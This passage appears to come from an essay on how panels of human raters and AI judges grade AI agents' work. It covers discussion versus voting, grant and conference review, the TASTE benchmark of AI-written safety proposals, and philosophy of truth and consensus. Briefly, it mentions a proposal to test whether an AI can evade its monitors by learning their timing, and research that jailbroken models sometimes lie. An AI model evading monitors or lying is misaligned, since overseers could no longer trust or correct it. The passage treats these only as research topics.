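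Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues didn't assign beliefs to their models, but they also found that discussion helped mixed groups and not groups of copies of the same model. Trios of small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated the number of disks in a jar. The averages of their first estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and their consensus answers were still poor, off by about 2.5. The trios also rated 100 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, half accepted for talks and half rejected. Their consensus ratings matched the conference's decisions somewhat better than the averages of their first ratings did, though these decisions are only a rough standard because human reviewers often disagree about papers. The researchers tested groups of copies on 20 of the papers and found no clear gain.

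In this study, the researchers told the models to reach a consensus, and nearly all groups did. Seeking agreement is therefore not always harmful. However, the best single model was more accurate than the mixed group's consensus on both tasks. Google's model was best at counting disks and Anthropic's at judging papers, so an organiser would have needed to know in advance which model to trust for each task.

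*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared decision rules more directly. Three AI agents built on the same small model, Llama 3 8B, discussed a question and then either voted or continued until enough of them agreed. Consensus was better by an average of 2.8 percentage points on tests of knowledge, and voting by 13.2 points on tests of reasoning. The advantage of voting ranged from 0.2 points on questions that require several steps to 26.4 on murder mysteries. The agents that voted also talked for longer, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4, so the decision rule may not explain the whole difference. People seem to show the opposite pattern, since discussion has helped them most on reasoning puzzles, so results from AI panels may not apply to human raters.

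### What could explain the different results

The experiments differ in several ways that might determine whether discussion helps. Researchers have tested only some of these explanations on people.

| Discussion may help more when | Evidence from people | Evidence from AI models |
|---|---|---|
| someone can demonstrate the answer | Tested: crowds improved dramatically on logic problems but unevenly on estimates | Unclear: small models did better with voting on reasoning tests |
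| members share facts that others lack | Tested: Winquist and Larson found that decisions depended on this | Not tested in these studies |
| members think differently | Partly tested: planted disagreement didn't help in the experiment by Stasser and Titus | Tested: mixed groups gained and copies didn't |
| agreement is optional | Not compared directly in these studies | Tested: compulsory agreement did worse among copies |

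The best-supported explanations for why discussion corrects errors in human panels are that someone can demonstrate the right answer and that members share information the others lack. When raters have all seen the same work and disagree about a matter of taste, none of them can prove an answer or add new facts, so they may learn only who is most confident.

These two explanations don't cover the groups that Navajas and colleagues studied in Buenos Aires, which improved on general-knowledge estimates that nobody could prove, perhaps because people could still reason from something they knew to a better guess. Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, point out that most research comparing discussion with separate judgements has used fairly simple problems like these. Grading a large software project or a set of floor plans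 requires people to weigh many facts at once, as the students choosing a candidate had to.

Diversity is easier to study in AI models than in people, because a researcher can copy a model exactly. Three human raters with the same training will still notice different things, so the failure of identical copies is a more serious warning for panels of AI judges than for human panels. But people can share a misconception, as many participants in the debate experiments did. The results from Stasser and Titus also suggest that it isn't enough for members to prefer different answers. Their members disagreed about B and C while the facts in favour of A remained scattered among them.

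Requiring agreement can't by itself explain why discussion helped some groups of people and not others. Discussion didn't help the students choosing a candidate, who had to reach a joint decision, or the people in the chat rooms, who were free to disagree. It did help the groups in Buenos Aires, who were trying to reach a consensus, and the festival crowds solving logic problems, who didn't need to agree. Requiring agreement may still do harm by making a correct dissenter give in, but nobody can tell how much from these experiments because they also differ in their questions, participants and time limits.

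An experiment on raters could distinguish between these explanations. The organisers would need agent work with known faults, such as programs that fail a sound test. They could randomly assign panels to vote, to discuss and then vote privately, or to discuss until they agree. In half the panels, every rater would see all the evidence, and in the other half, only one rater would see the part that reveals the fault. To reliably detect an improvement from 89.6% to 94.4%, the gain from persuasive dissenters in the earlier example, the organisers would need about 500 verdicts per method. They would need more if each panel judged many items, because verdicts from the same panel aren't independent.

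## Whether another panel would reach the same verdict

An experiment with known faults can show whether discussion helps, but nobody has a list of the faults in most advertisements, floor plans or research proposals. Without one, organisers may take agreement within the panel as a sign that its verdicts are sound. This is reasonable if the raters judged alone, because something about the work probably led them to the same answer. After a discussion, they could also agree because one of them spoke first or refused to give in. Their verdicts are no longer independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that other competent raters would say the same.

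The organiser can find out whether another panel would reach the same verdict by asking people who weren't on the first one. In an invented example, two panels of three judge the same yes-or-no questions, and each rater is independently right 80% of the time. Each panel discusses every question until its members agree, but the two panels never communicate.

| How the discussions go | Agreement inside a panel | Panel's accuracy | Agreement between the panels | Agreement with one held-out rater |
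|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows one member | 100% | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| Everyone follows the majority | 100% | 89.6% | 81.4% | 73.8% |
| Lone dissenters win 90% of the time when right and 10% when wrong | 100% | 94.4% | 89.4% | 76.6% |

An organiser couldn't tell these discussions apart by looking only at results within each panel, but comparison with a second panel would show large differences. Comparison with one held-out rater costs less but is less informative, because that rater's own mistakes hide much of the improvement. Even a perfect panel would match this rater only 80% of the time. Neither test can detect a mistake that all the raters share.

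### Grant panels and conference committees

Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) score grant applications alone, discuss them in a panel and then score them again. In 2017, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published an experiment that recreated this process with four panels of experienced NIH reviewers, all discussing the same pool of applications. Reviewers in the same panel agreed more after the discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another. An organiser who had run only one panel would have seen the increased agreement within it, but not the growing disagreement between panels.

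This is partly because reviewers corrected one another's use of the scale. The paper's title quotes one such remark, "Your comments are meaner than your score." Each panel could then settle on its own idea of what a score meant. The DevAI experts ran the same risk when they agreed on how to read unclear requirements, since three other experts might have agreed on different readings. Organisers can reduce this problem by giving every panel the same worked examples for each score.

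In 2018, Pier and colleagues found no agreement among 43 reviewers about the quality of 25 applications, based on judgements made before any discussion. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than their scores for different applications. However, the NIH had funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing only good applications. They would probably have agreed more if the pool had included some hopeless ones.

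NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on 37.5%, so kappa was only about 0.3. When the conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted.

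The NeurIPS committees mostly agreed about which papers to reject, as the Remote Labor Index raters did when almost every project failed. The NeurIPS experiments didn't compare decisions before and after discussion, so we can't tell from them whether discussion made the committees more or less consistent. They do show that a decision can look settled to a committee and still depend heavily on who its members are.

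### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used outside raters to test discussion of which AI safety research proposals are worth pursuing, a question with no answer key. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to test whether an AI system can get past its monitors more easily after seeing signs of how they work, such as how long they take to respond.

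Four researchers judged the proposals for each question. Working alone, each scored every proposal from 1, for typical output from a language model, to 5, for an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements. Afterwards, all four revised their own scores and confidence. As in the IDEA protocol, they could learn from the discussion without having to agree on a verdict. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for solo work and four for discussion.

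The two pairs didn't discuss the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could test each pair's judgments against the other's. When a researcher scored one proposal above another, the team checked whether the researchers in the other pair had the same preference at the same stage. With ties left out, random scores would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the opposite pair before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
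|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues' main result is an increase from 53% for all judgements before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence judgements afterwards. This comparison changes two things at once, adding a discussion and dropping the less confident judgements.

Across all confidence levels, discussion didn't raise agreement with the opposite pair, which went from 53% to 49%, a drop that could easily be chance. Keeping only the strong-confidence judgements raised agreement from 53% to 59% without any discussion. Discussion seems to account for the further rise from 59% to 68%, but these figures come from only 70 preferences before discussion and 58 afterwards. Even if all those preferences were independent, the nine-point difference would have a standard error of about 8.5 points.

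The discussion may also have changed the researchers' confidence in their judgements more than the judgements themselves. Suppose the researchers have 100 preferences, 20 of them held with strong confidence, and outsiders share 12 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80. During the discussion, the researchers change no preferences but lower their confidence in four of the 20. If outsiders disagree with all four, agreement on the strong-confidence preferences rises from 60% (12 of 20) to 75% (12 of 16), while overall agreement stays at 52%.

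The real counts fit this pattern. Before discussion, the opposite pair agreed with about 41 of the 70 strong-confidence preferences and disagreed with about 29. Afterwards, it agreed with about 40 of 58 and disagreed with about 18. Agreements hardly changed, while disagreements fell by more than a third. This isn't proof, because the researchers in the opposite pair also revised their scores. But if the pattern is real, the discussion was still useful because it showed the organiser which verdicts to doubt, even if it corrected none of them.

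Baig and colleagues also checked whether averaging two people's scores would work as well as having them talk. They took the strong-confidence preferences from before the discussion, averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's, and kept the preferences where the averages differed by at least one point. The opposite pair agreed with 57% of these 44 preferences, compared with 59% without averaging and 68% after discussion. They took this as a sign that discussion adds information that the separate scores lack.

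That is plausible, since people don't learn that they misread a proposal when their scores are simply averaged. But the researchers could revise their confidence after the discussion, while the averaging test used their original confidence. Discussion might therefore have done better because it helped them separate the doubtful preferences from the safe ones. A fairer test would apply both procedures to the same fixed set of preferences. It would also need more data, because the 11-point gap between averaging and discussion has a standard error of nearly 10 points.

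The 68% also depends heavily on one researcher, who supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence preferences. The opposite pairs agreed with 62% of these, compared with 59% of all the preferences that researcher had formed alone. Six others supplied the remaining 28, and three supplied none. Agreement was higher for all seven contributors than it had been for their solo judgements, which is encouraging, but four of them supplied only two to four preferences each.

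### Which disagreements a discussion can remove

The team recorded the discussions, then had Claude Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause. An AI model also drew up the categories, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates. The last column of the table is an assessment of what would settle each kind of dispute.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements | What could settle it |
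|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% | Evidence, often from running the experiment |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | A weighting fixed in advance |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Pointing to the passage |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Showing them the earlier work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
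| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | It depends on the case |

Discussion is best suited to correcting misreadings and gaps in knowledge, which together caused 26% of the disagreements. These corrections should also increase agreement with people outside the discussion. If two pairs separately notice what a proposal really says, they move towards the same reading of it.

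When a proposal is confusingly written, one pair can agree on what it probably means while the other pair may agree on something else. Discussion then increases agreement within each pair but not between them, much as the NIH panels diverged when each adjusted its own scale. The organiser would do better to rewrite the proposal and ask everyone to score it again.

The remaining large causes, different expectations and different priorities, account for 44% of the disagreements. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, leave detectable traces, because she thought it was a simple first step that other work could build on. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Each understood the other's reasons, but their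 rankings barely changed. More discussion would probably not have helped, because they disagreed about how much novelty matters.

Before discussion, outsiders agreed with 53% of preferences. If their disagreements had the same causes as those within the pairs, and discussion had removed every misreading and knowledge gap, about a quarter of the disagreements would have disappeared and agreement would have risen to roughly 65%. Agreement after discussion was actually 49%, so the pairs either left many of these mistakes uncorrected or introduced new differences that cancelled out the gains. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialities, which should reduce disagreements caused by different expectations.

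### Filtering for pairs that outsiders would judge the same way

Agreement of 49% is useless for testing an AI model, since a model that understood one pair perfectly would seem to be guessing when compared with the other. In a summary of the study, Baig and colleagues argue that human judgement has to serve as ground truth for tasks this hard to verify, and that they therefore looked for cases in which people agree. They built the benchmark from pairs of proposals in three steps:

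1. Keep a pair only if one researcher had scored both proposals with strong confidence after discussion. That researcher's preference becomes the label.
2. Keep it only if the two scores differ by at least two points.
3. Let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs.

Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement with outsiders from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, although only 18 preferences were left. For proposals that answered different questions, agreement rose from 64% to 79%. This makes sense because a researcher who scores two proposals 2 and 4 has seen a clear difference, while one who scores them 3 and 4 might reverse the scores on another day.

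The first two steps left 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The cap reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Outsiders agreed with the labels 77% of the time. This figure covers only 85 pairs because the other seven produced only ties.

For most pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no outsider had scored both. The team therefore randomly drew one outsider's score for each proposal and compared them. If a strict researcher scored the better proposal and a lenient one scored the worse, the worse proposal could get the higher score, so the 77% may be slightly too low. When the team used only outsiders who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but that covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

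Baig and colleagues selected pairs by the labelling researcher's own confidence and scores, without looking at whether outsiders agreed with the researcher's preference. This is much better than keeping only the pairs on which outsiders agreed. If everyone had scored the proposals by tossing a coin, outsiders would still match about half of the preferences, and keeping only those pairs would produce 100% agreement. The benchmark still contains 16 pairs on which most of the outside comparisons contradict the label.

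The filter isn't completely independent of the outsiders, though, because the team justified its thresholds by showing that they raised agreement in the same data. Strong confidence after discussion with a two-point gap was the best of the 12 combinations it examined, and the best of several small samples tends to look better than it would in a new one. Another reason for caution is that agreement was much lower on an additional batch of 24 questions, which the team left out of the benchmark. The team based the proposals for that batch on published papers, and only four of the ten researchers took part. These changes in procedure might explain the difference, but a new panel judging the 92 pairs would provide a firmer estimate than the current 77%.

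Four proposals also strongly influence the result. Each appears in ten pairs, so a mistaken score for one of them could affect more than a tenth of the benchmark. Without those four, 52 pairs remain and agreement with outsiders drops to about 70%. When the team randomly varied which pairs to discard, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

Even if 77% is accurate, it applies only to clear cases. Of the 135 proposals, 85 don't appear in the benchmark, and in each remaining pair a confident researcher saw a large difference. Someone choosing between several promising projects faces closer decisions than these. An AI judge that did well on the benchmark might still not help with them, and the unfiltered scores suggest that a second group of researchers might not agree on them either.

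### How AI models compared with the outsiders

Baig and colleagues gave 19 AI models the same instructions as the researchers, along with both proposals in each pair, and asked which one the researcher had scored higher. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, at 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about five points of 50%. The best of 19 such models would usually score about 60%, so Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence of skill.

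Other results suggest that Fable 5's performance wasn't only luck. When it could reason for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. But small changes in the instructions moved other scores about as much. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own.

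The models also seem to have used a different standard from the researchers. The instructions told everyone to focus on the quality of an idea, not on how well it answered the original question. But when both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 matched the label only 31% of the time. Hiding the question raised this to 47%. Across five leading models, hiding it raised average agreement with the label by 17 percentage points on these pairs and made no difference on the others. Only 18 pairs shared a question, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it shows how a model can do worse than guessing by consistently rewarding something the raters have agreed to ignore.

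Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the 19, scored 56%, five points more than Claude Opus 5, the newest.

The gap between Fable 5 (60%) and people (77%) is hard to interpret. The outsiders had discussed the proposals with a partner before giving their final scores, while each model worked alone. On the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%, which narrows the gap from 17 points to about 8. With so few pairs, either figure could be off by several points.

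A low score also shows only that a model can't predict what these researchers prefer, and the model may still be able to choose good research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) judged research decisions by their results instead. On eight AI research tasks, a person or a model decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached scores comparable to those of the best human expert on each task with less than half the computing time on average. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient as the expert.

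These tasks gave quick, measurable feedback, which most of the safety proposals would not, so the result doesn't show that the researchers preferred the wrong proposals. To find out whether their shared preferences identify better research, someone would have to carry out a random sample of the proposals, including ones the researchers rejected, and compare the findings.

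## Whether agreement can make a verdict true

Anyone who asks whether researchers' shared preferences identify better research assumes that a proposal can be better or worse than all of those researchers think. Some judgements about an AI system's work can obviously be wrong even when every rater agrees. If three raters agree that a program deletes a file, and the file is still there after the program runs, they are wrong. But if a chatbot's joke makes a whole audience laugh, it is hard to see how they could all be wrong that it was funny to them.

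### Facts, responses and standards

Whether a program deletes a file doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The ground truth is the state of the disk after the program has run, and raters can only discover it. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) defines ground truth as information that people know to be true from objective evidence, which fits this case well.

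Whether a joke is funny to a particular audience does depend on people, because the ground truth is how members of that audience would react if they heard it in ordinary circumstances. Their reactions may differ, in which case the ground truth is a distribution of reactions, and a comedian can still be wrong about it.

Many grades mix several questions. Suppose an agent writes a market report for a client who is deciding whether to open a shop, and raters must say whether the report is good enough to send. They are really answering at least three questions:

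| Question | What makes an answer right | What the raters' agreement can do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the sales figures match their source? | The source | Provide evidence |
| Will the client follow the argument? | The client's reaction | Provide evidence, especially if the raters resemble the client |
| How many minor errors are acceptable? | A decision by the client or the firm | Settle the matter, if the raters have the authority to decide |

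Agreement can make an answer right only when the question is how many errors are acceptable. If the organiser lets the raters set the limit and they agree on two minor errors, two is the limit for that evaluation. Agreeing on a wrong sales figure doesn't make it right. "Ground truth" for the overall grade therefore means the facts and the client's likely reaction, measured against a standard that somebody has chosen. Two panels with different standards could give the same report different grades without either making a mistake.

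### Truth as what inquirers would agree on

Some philosophers have tied truth to agreement even for plain facts. In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, explains that Peirce was thinking of a mathematical limit. Someone who calculates π gets closer to it with every decimal place but never finishes. Inquirers can likewise keep getting closer to the truth without ever being certain that they have it.

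Peirce wanted to clarify what people commit to when they call a belief true. Someone who says it is true that the program deletes the file expects that further investigation will not overturn the claim, however many people rerun the program, search the disk or read the system's logs. Three raters who agree today have not carried out that investigation. Peirce wrote that reality is independent of what any finite number of people think about it, and Legg concludes that no number of agreeing inquirers guarantees truth.

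The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed a related theory in a 1973 essay, and *De Peirce a Habermas* (Martins, 1979) treats the two theories as part of one tradition. Habermas proposed that a claim is true if everyone who could join a discussion of it would agree under ideal conditions. Under these conditions, anyone may take part and make or question claims, nobody faces pressure or threats, and people are persuaded only by the better argument. In the late 1990s he gave up this account for factual claims, because even a claim that people have justified as well as they can may be false. He kept a version of it for moral norms.

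An ordinary grading panel is far from this ideal. It has a few members and a deadline, and one member may supervise the others. Even a much better panel would face a problem that Hilary Putnam met when he tried to explain truth as what people could justifiably assert under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains that to know conditions are ideal, people would have to step outside their own theories, which Putnam thought impossible, or judge by those same theories, which is circular. A defender of Habermas can reply that the ideal is still useful for criticising real discussions. If a junior rater was afraid to speak, the organiser can tell that the discussion fell short without knowing what a perfect one would look like.

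Another objection is that these theories get the explanation backwards. Raters who inspect the disk agree that the file is gone because it is gone. If their agreement made the file gone, it would be a mystery why careful raters agree. Peirce can accept that the fact explains the agreement. He imagined persuading himself and everyone else that the inkstand on his table was an optical illusion, and thought that cameras, scales and new witnesses would eventually force people to recognise that it was real. On his view, the inkstand explains the eventual agreement, and the prospect of that agreement explains what we commit ourselves to when we call the belief in the inkstand true.

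Critics also point to facts that nobody will ever recover. Legg discusses whether Winston Churchill sneezed exactly twice more than Franklin Roosevelt on a certain day in 1941. Similarly, an agent might create and delete a temporary file on a machine that someone later destroys. The file seems to have existed whether or not anyone could ever find out. Peirce warned against declaring any fact beyond discovery. The philosopher Auguste Comte had called the chemical composition of stars unknowable shortly before the spectroscope made it possible to determine. Comte's mistake is a good reason not to give up on a particular question, but it doesn't show that every question has an answer that inquirers would reach.

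Richard Rorty went much further than Peirce and once described truth as roughly what our peers will let us get away with saying. Taken literally, this means a panel could make its verdict true by accepting it, and the same verdict would be false in front of a stricter panel that rejected it. Many philosophers objected for this reason. Rorty admitted that the phrase was provocative, and at other times he denied that truth needed a definition.

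More recent pragmatists, such as Cheryl Misak and Huw Price, focus on how people who disagree use the idea of truth. Suppose two raters are sincere and have good reasons, but one says a program deletes a file and the other says it doesn't. If only sincerity and good reasons mattered, neither would have anything to correct. They look for further evidence because they assume one of them must be wrong. A panel that treated agreement as truth would lose that reason to keep checking once everyone agreed.

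### Properties that depend on responses

It is easier to defend a link between truth and people's reactions for properties such as being funny, frightening or easy to read. Philosophers call these response-dependent, a term that Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. A typical definition has this form:

a joke is funny to an audience if it would amuse members of that audience under suitable conditions

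The joke is plausibly funny to these people because it amuses them, whereas raters agree that the file is gone because it is gone. If every member of the audience laughed under suitable conditions, no further fact about the joke could show that they were wrong.

A panel can still be wrong. The raters may not belong to the audience, as when engineers in their thirties judge jokes for eight-year-olds. They may belong to it but judge under poor conditions, such as after reading 200 other jokes or in a language they barely know. A small panel may also differ from the audience as a whole by chance.

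The definition also has to specify the suitable conditions independently of the right answer. If "suitable" just means whatever conditions lead people to the right answer, the definition is empty, because nobody could count as wrong. The philosopher Crispin Wright stressed this point. An organiser might specify that raters are fluent in the language, are hearing the joke for the first time and have judged no more than 20 others that day. People can criticise these conditions, but they can also check whether a panel met them.

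Discussion can make raters worse judges of such properties. It can help a rater who misheard a word, but a rater who has had a joke explained no longer hears it as the audience would. Similarly, three raters who have spent ten minutes working out a confusing paragraph in a user manual may all now understand it, while a customer reading it for the first time would be lost. The raters' first private reactions are therefore the better evidence. A later consensus that the paragraph is clear may be false even though the raters are honestly describing how it now seems to them.

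### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Most grades depend partly on facts that agreement can't create, but agreement may still be good evidence of them. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that someone who can't check a claim independently may infer it from a consensus among experts only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of why they agree.

Expert agreement has several other possible explanations. The experts may have been right by luck, or shared evidence or prejudices may have misled them. They may also have had reasons to agree that had nothing to do with the truth. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

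Miller proposes three conditions that make these explanations less likely:

1. **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by the claim and accept the same kinds of evidence. Miller gives a United Nations population conference in 1994 as a possible failure, because its agreed text left phrases such as "women's empowerment" open to different readings.
2. **Independent lines of evidence.** Different methods appear to support the same conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
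3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds and interests, so a single bias is less likely to have influenced them all.

Miller argues that the third condition is needed even when the evidence is varied. His example is an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by both studies of patients and chemical studies of smoke. Then it emerges that tobacco companies funded all of the studies. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

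Diversity alone isn't enough either. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, holds that shared knowledge must also be the best explanation of the agreement. According to Miller, Tucker thinks this likely when a large and varied group agrees without coercion, because different biases would rarely lead everyone to the same view. Miller's counterexample is the belief, held for about 30 years from the mid-1950s, that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the rival bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies profited from treating ulcers as a chronic illness. These separate influences all favoured the same mistake. Raters could likewise prefer long chatbot answers for different reasons, one because length suggests effort, another because it seems polite, and a third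 because they had no time to look for errors.

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and the DevAI experts met some better than others. Their discussion gave them a chance to agree on what unclear requirements meant. They had also used somewhat different methods, since one cared whether the code ran while another judged it by eye. But all three co-wrote the study they were grading for, so they were not very diverse. Their verdicts could still be right. As Miller points out, people can have excellent reasons for a claim even when their agreement adds nothing to those reasons.

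Miller doesn't require unanimity. If each of 100 people is independently 95% likely to accept a claim, all 100 will accept it only about 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it about 99% of the time. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a little dissent can make a consensus better evidence, because it suggests that the experts didn't simply adopt the majority view. The argument applies to claims that experts could plausibly be wrong about, not to settled matters such as the shape of the Earth.

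In an invented example, each rater on a grading panel is right 80% of the time. Raters vote independently on nine panels in ten, and on the tenth they all copy one member.

| First-round vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Seven raters, unanimous | 93.1% |
| Seven raters, six to one | 99.9% |
| Three raters, unanimous | 95.2% |
| Three raters, two to one | 80.0% |

Seven raters rarely all agree unless they are copying one another, so a lone dissenter is a reassuring sign that they judged independently. But three independent raters often agree, and a dissenter among them removes a large part of the evidence for the verdict. Dellsén's argument therefore gives an organiser no reason to prefer split verdicts from the usual small panel.

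### Agreeing to let a grade stand

Sometimes a panel agrees on a grade that some of its members don't think is right. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group holds a view when its members jointly commit to it as a body. Andersen (2017) explains that, on this account, no member has to believe the view personally. They only have to express their willingness to let it stand as the group's.

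Miller, following the philosopher K. Brad Wray, calls this acceptance and distinguishes it from belief. People can't usually choose what to believe, but they can choose to take a claim for granted because it serves a purpose. Suppose two raters think the market report is good enough to send, but the third thinks its sales forecast is too weak. The panel has to deliver a grade by Friday, so the third rater agrees to record a pass. The panel now has a consensus, but the third rater has seen no new evidence and still believes the report should fail.

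Beatty and Moore's *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) defends a version of this procedure, which they call deliberative acceptance. They think requiring unanimity encourages scientists to hide their disagreements. According to excerpts in Gibson's *Scientists speaking with one voice* (2015), Beatty and Moore would have more confidence in a conclusion if the group had tested it against a serious alternative, and if the minority felt heard and treated as equals and then agreed to let the conclusion stand as the group's. The report would openly mention the continuing disagreement. Dang's *Minority Reports* (2023) similarly recommends that scientists who lack a consensus publish the minority's reasons and evidence along with the majority's.

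A grading panel could follow this advice by asking each rater two questions in private: "Do you think the report is good enough?" and "Are you willing to let the panel's grade stand?" In the example, the raters would split two to one on the first question and all say yes to the second. The first set of answers is the one to use as evidence about the report. The second shows that the panel's members can support its decision, which may be all a firm needs before sending the report. Training an AI judge on the recorded pass alone would teach it that all three raters approved of the forecast.

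Miller treats scientific consensus in general as a kind of acceptance, but still thinks it can indicate knowledge under the right conditions. Whether agreement is evidence depends on why people accept the claim. If the third rater had given way because a colleague found the data behind the forecast, the agreement would be better evidence than the original vote.

Even when everyone has agreed freely, the agreement can make errors harder to correct. On Gilbert's account, members of a group may rebuke someone who breaks a joint commitment, which discourages them from doubting the group's view or looking at evidence against it. A rater who finds a serious error the following week might therefore hesitate to mention it. An organiser can reduce this risk by setting a date for corrections and making clear that reopening a verdict is part of the job.

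### Expert labels in a hospital

Experts can meet high professional standards and still produce labels that leave out much of what they know. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as they decided whether to adopt five AI tools. Most of the managers were practising radiologists. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

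The tools had impressive published results. One estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand, and scored 0.989 for telling normal from abnormal cases, where 1 is perfect. Another looked for breast cancer on mammograms and scored 0.93, 0.11 higher than radiologists did. The others outlined brain tumours, classified breast lesions on ultrasound images and moved urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. The managers checked who had labelled the data and were reassured by the experts' qualifications. But when they tried the tools in their own department, all five performed poorly.

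The managers then looked at how the experts had produced their labels. For the mammogram tool, radiologists had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that people and AI would have the same information. Radiologists normally compare a new mammogram with previous ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues present these readings as the tool's ground truth, but in their summary of the tools they list biopsy results instead. The readings may therefore have been the human scores that the tool beat. In that case, the tool's lead would partly result from denying the radiologists the earlier images.

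The brain tumour tool raised a different problem. The hospital had compared the tool's outlines with those of a senior specialist, and when the managers examined one of the specialist's outlines, they found patchy areas in the middle of the tumour. One manager said the outline was acceptable under the standard protocol, but wondered whether the protocol was any good. Several protocols existed, and they gave different results.

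Lebovitz and colleagues describe the labels as "know-what", the answers experts give, and contrast them with "know-how", the practices experts use to reach answers they can rely on. A radiologist who is unsure can look at older images, order another scan or consult a colleague. A label records only the conclusion, and sometimes the labelling procedure has kept experts from taking the steps that would have made the conclusion reliable.

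The study covers one hospital and tools that are now several years old. The local trials also relied mostly on the opinions of the hospital's own radiologists, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the tool was wrong. The managers recognised this, which is partly why they found the two breast cancer tools so hard to assess. They went ahead with the other three for practical reasons. The chest X-ray tool only changed the order in which radiologists saw patients, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it.

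### Agreeing on the wrong quantity

The doubtful tumour protocol illustrates a problem that psychologists call construct validity, a term that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made standard in 1955. A construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence, helpfulness or the thoroughness of a report. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended quality and not something else. A measure can be reliable without being valid. Specialists following a poor protocol could all draw the same outline every time, and it could still be useless for tracking the tumour.

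In an invented example, three raters judge whether 100 reports by an agent are well researched. Pressed for time, they all pass any report with at least ten references.

| | Well researched | Poorly researched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten references: all three pass it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Fewer than ten references: all three fail it | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The raters agree on every report, so their kappa is 1, but they are right about only 60 of the 100, barely better than tossing a coin. Adding raters with the same habit would not make the verdicts more accurate, and neither would a discussion confirming that they had all counted correctly. A held-out rater with the same habit would match them perfectly.

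Organisers can test for this problem by changing one feature of a report at a time. They could add ten irrelevant references to a poorly researched report and see whether the grade rises, or shorten a good report without removing any evidence and see whether the grade falls. They can also compare the grades with something the intended quality should predict. For example, a specialist who checks a random sample of claims from well-researched reports should find few errors.

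Trying different ways of asking also helps. Remote Labor Index did this before it replaced its checklists with a single question about what a reasonable client would accept. That question is closer to the intended quality, but it has its own construct validity problem because the raters are not the clients. The most direct test would be to send a sample of the accepted work to people who had commissioned similar projects, without telling them that an AI produced it, and see how many would pay for it.
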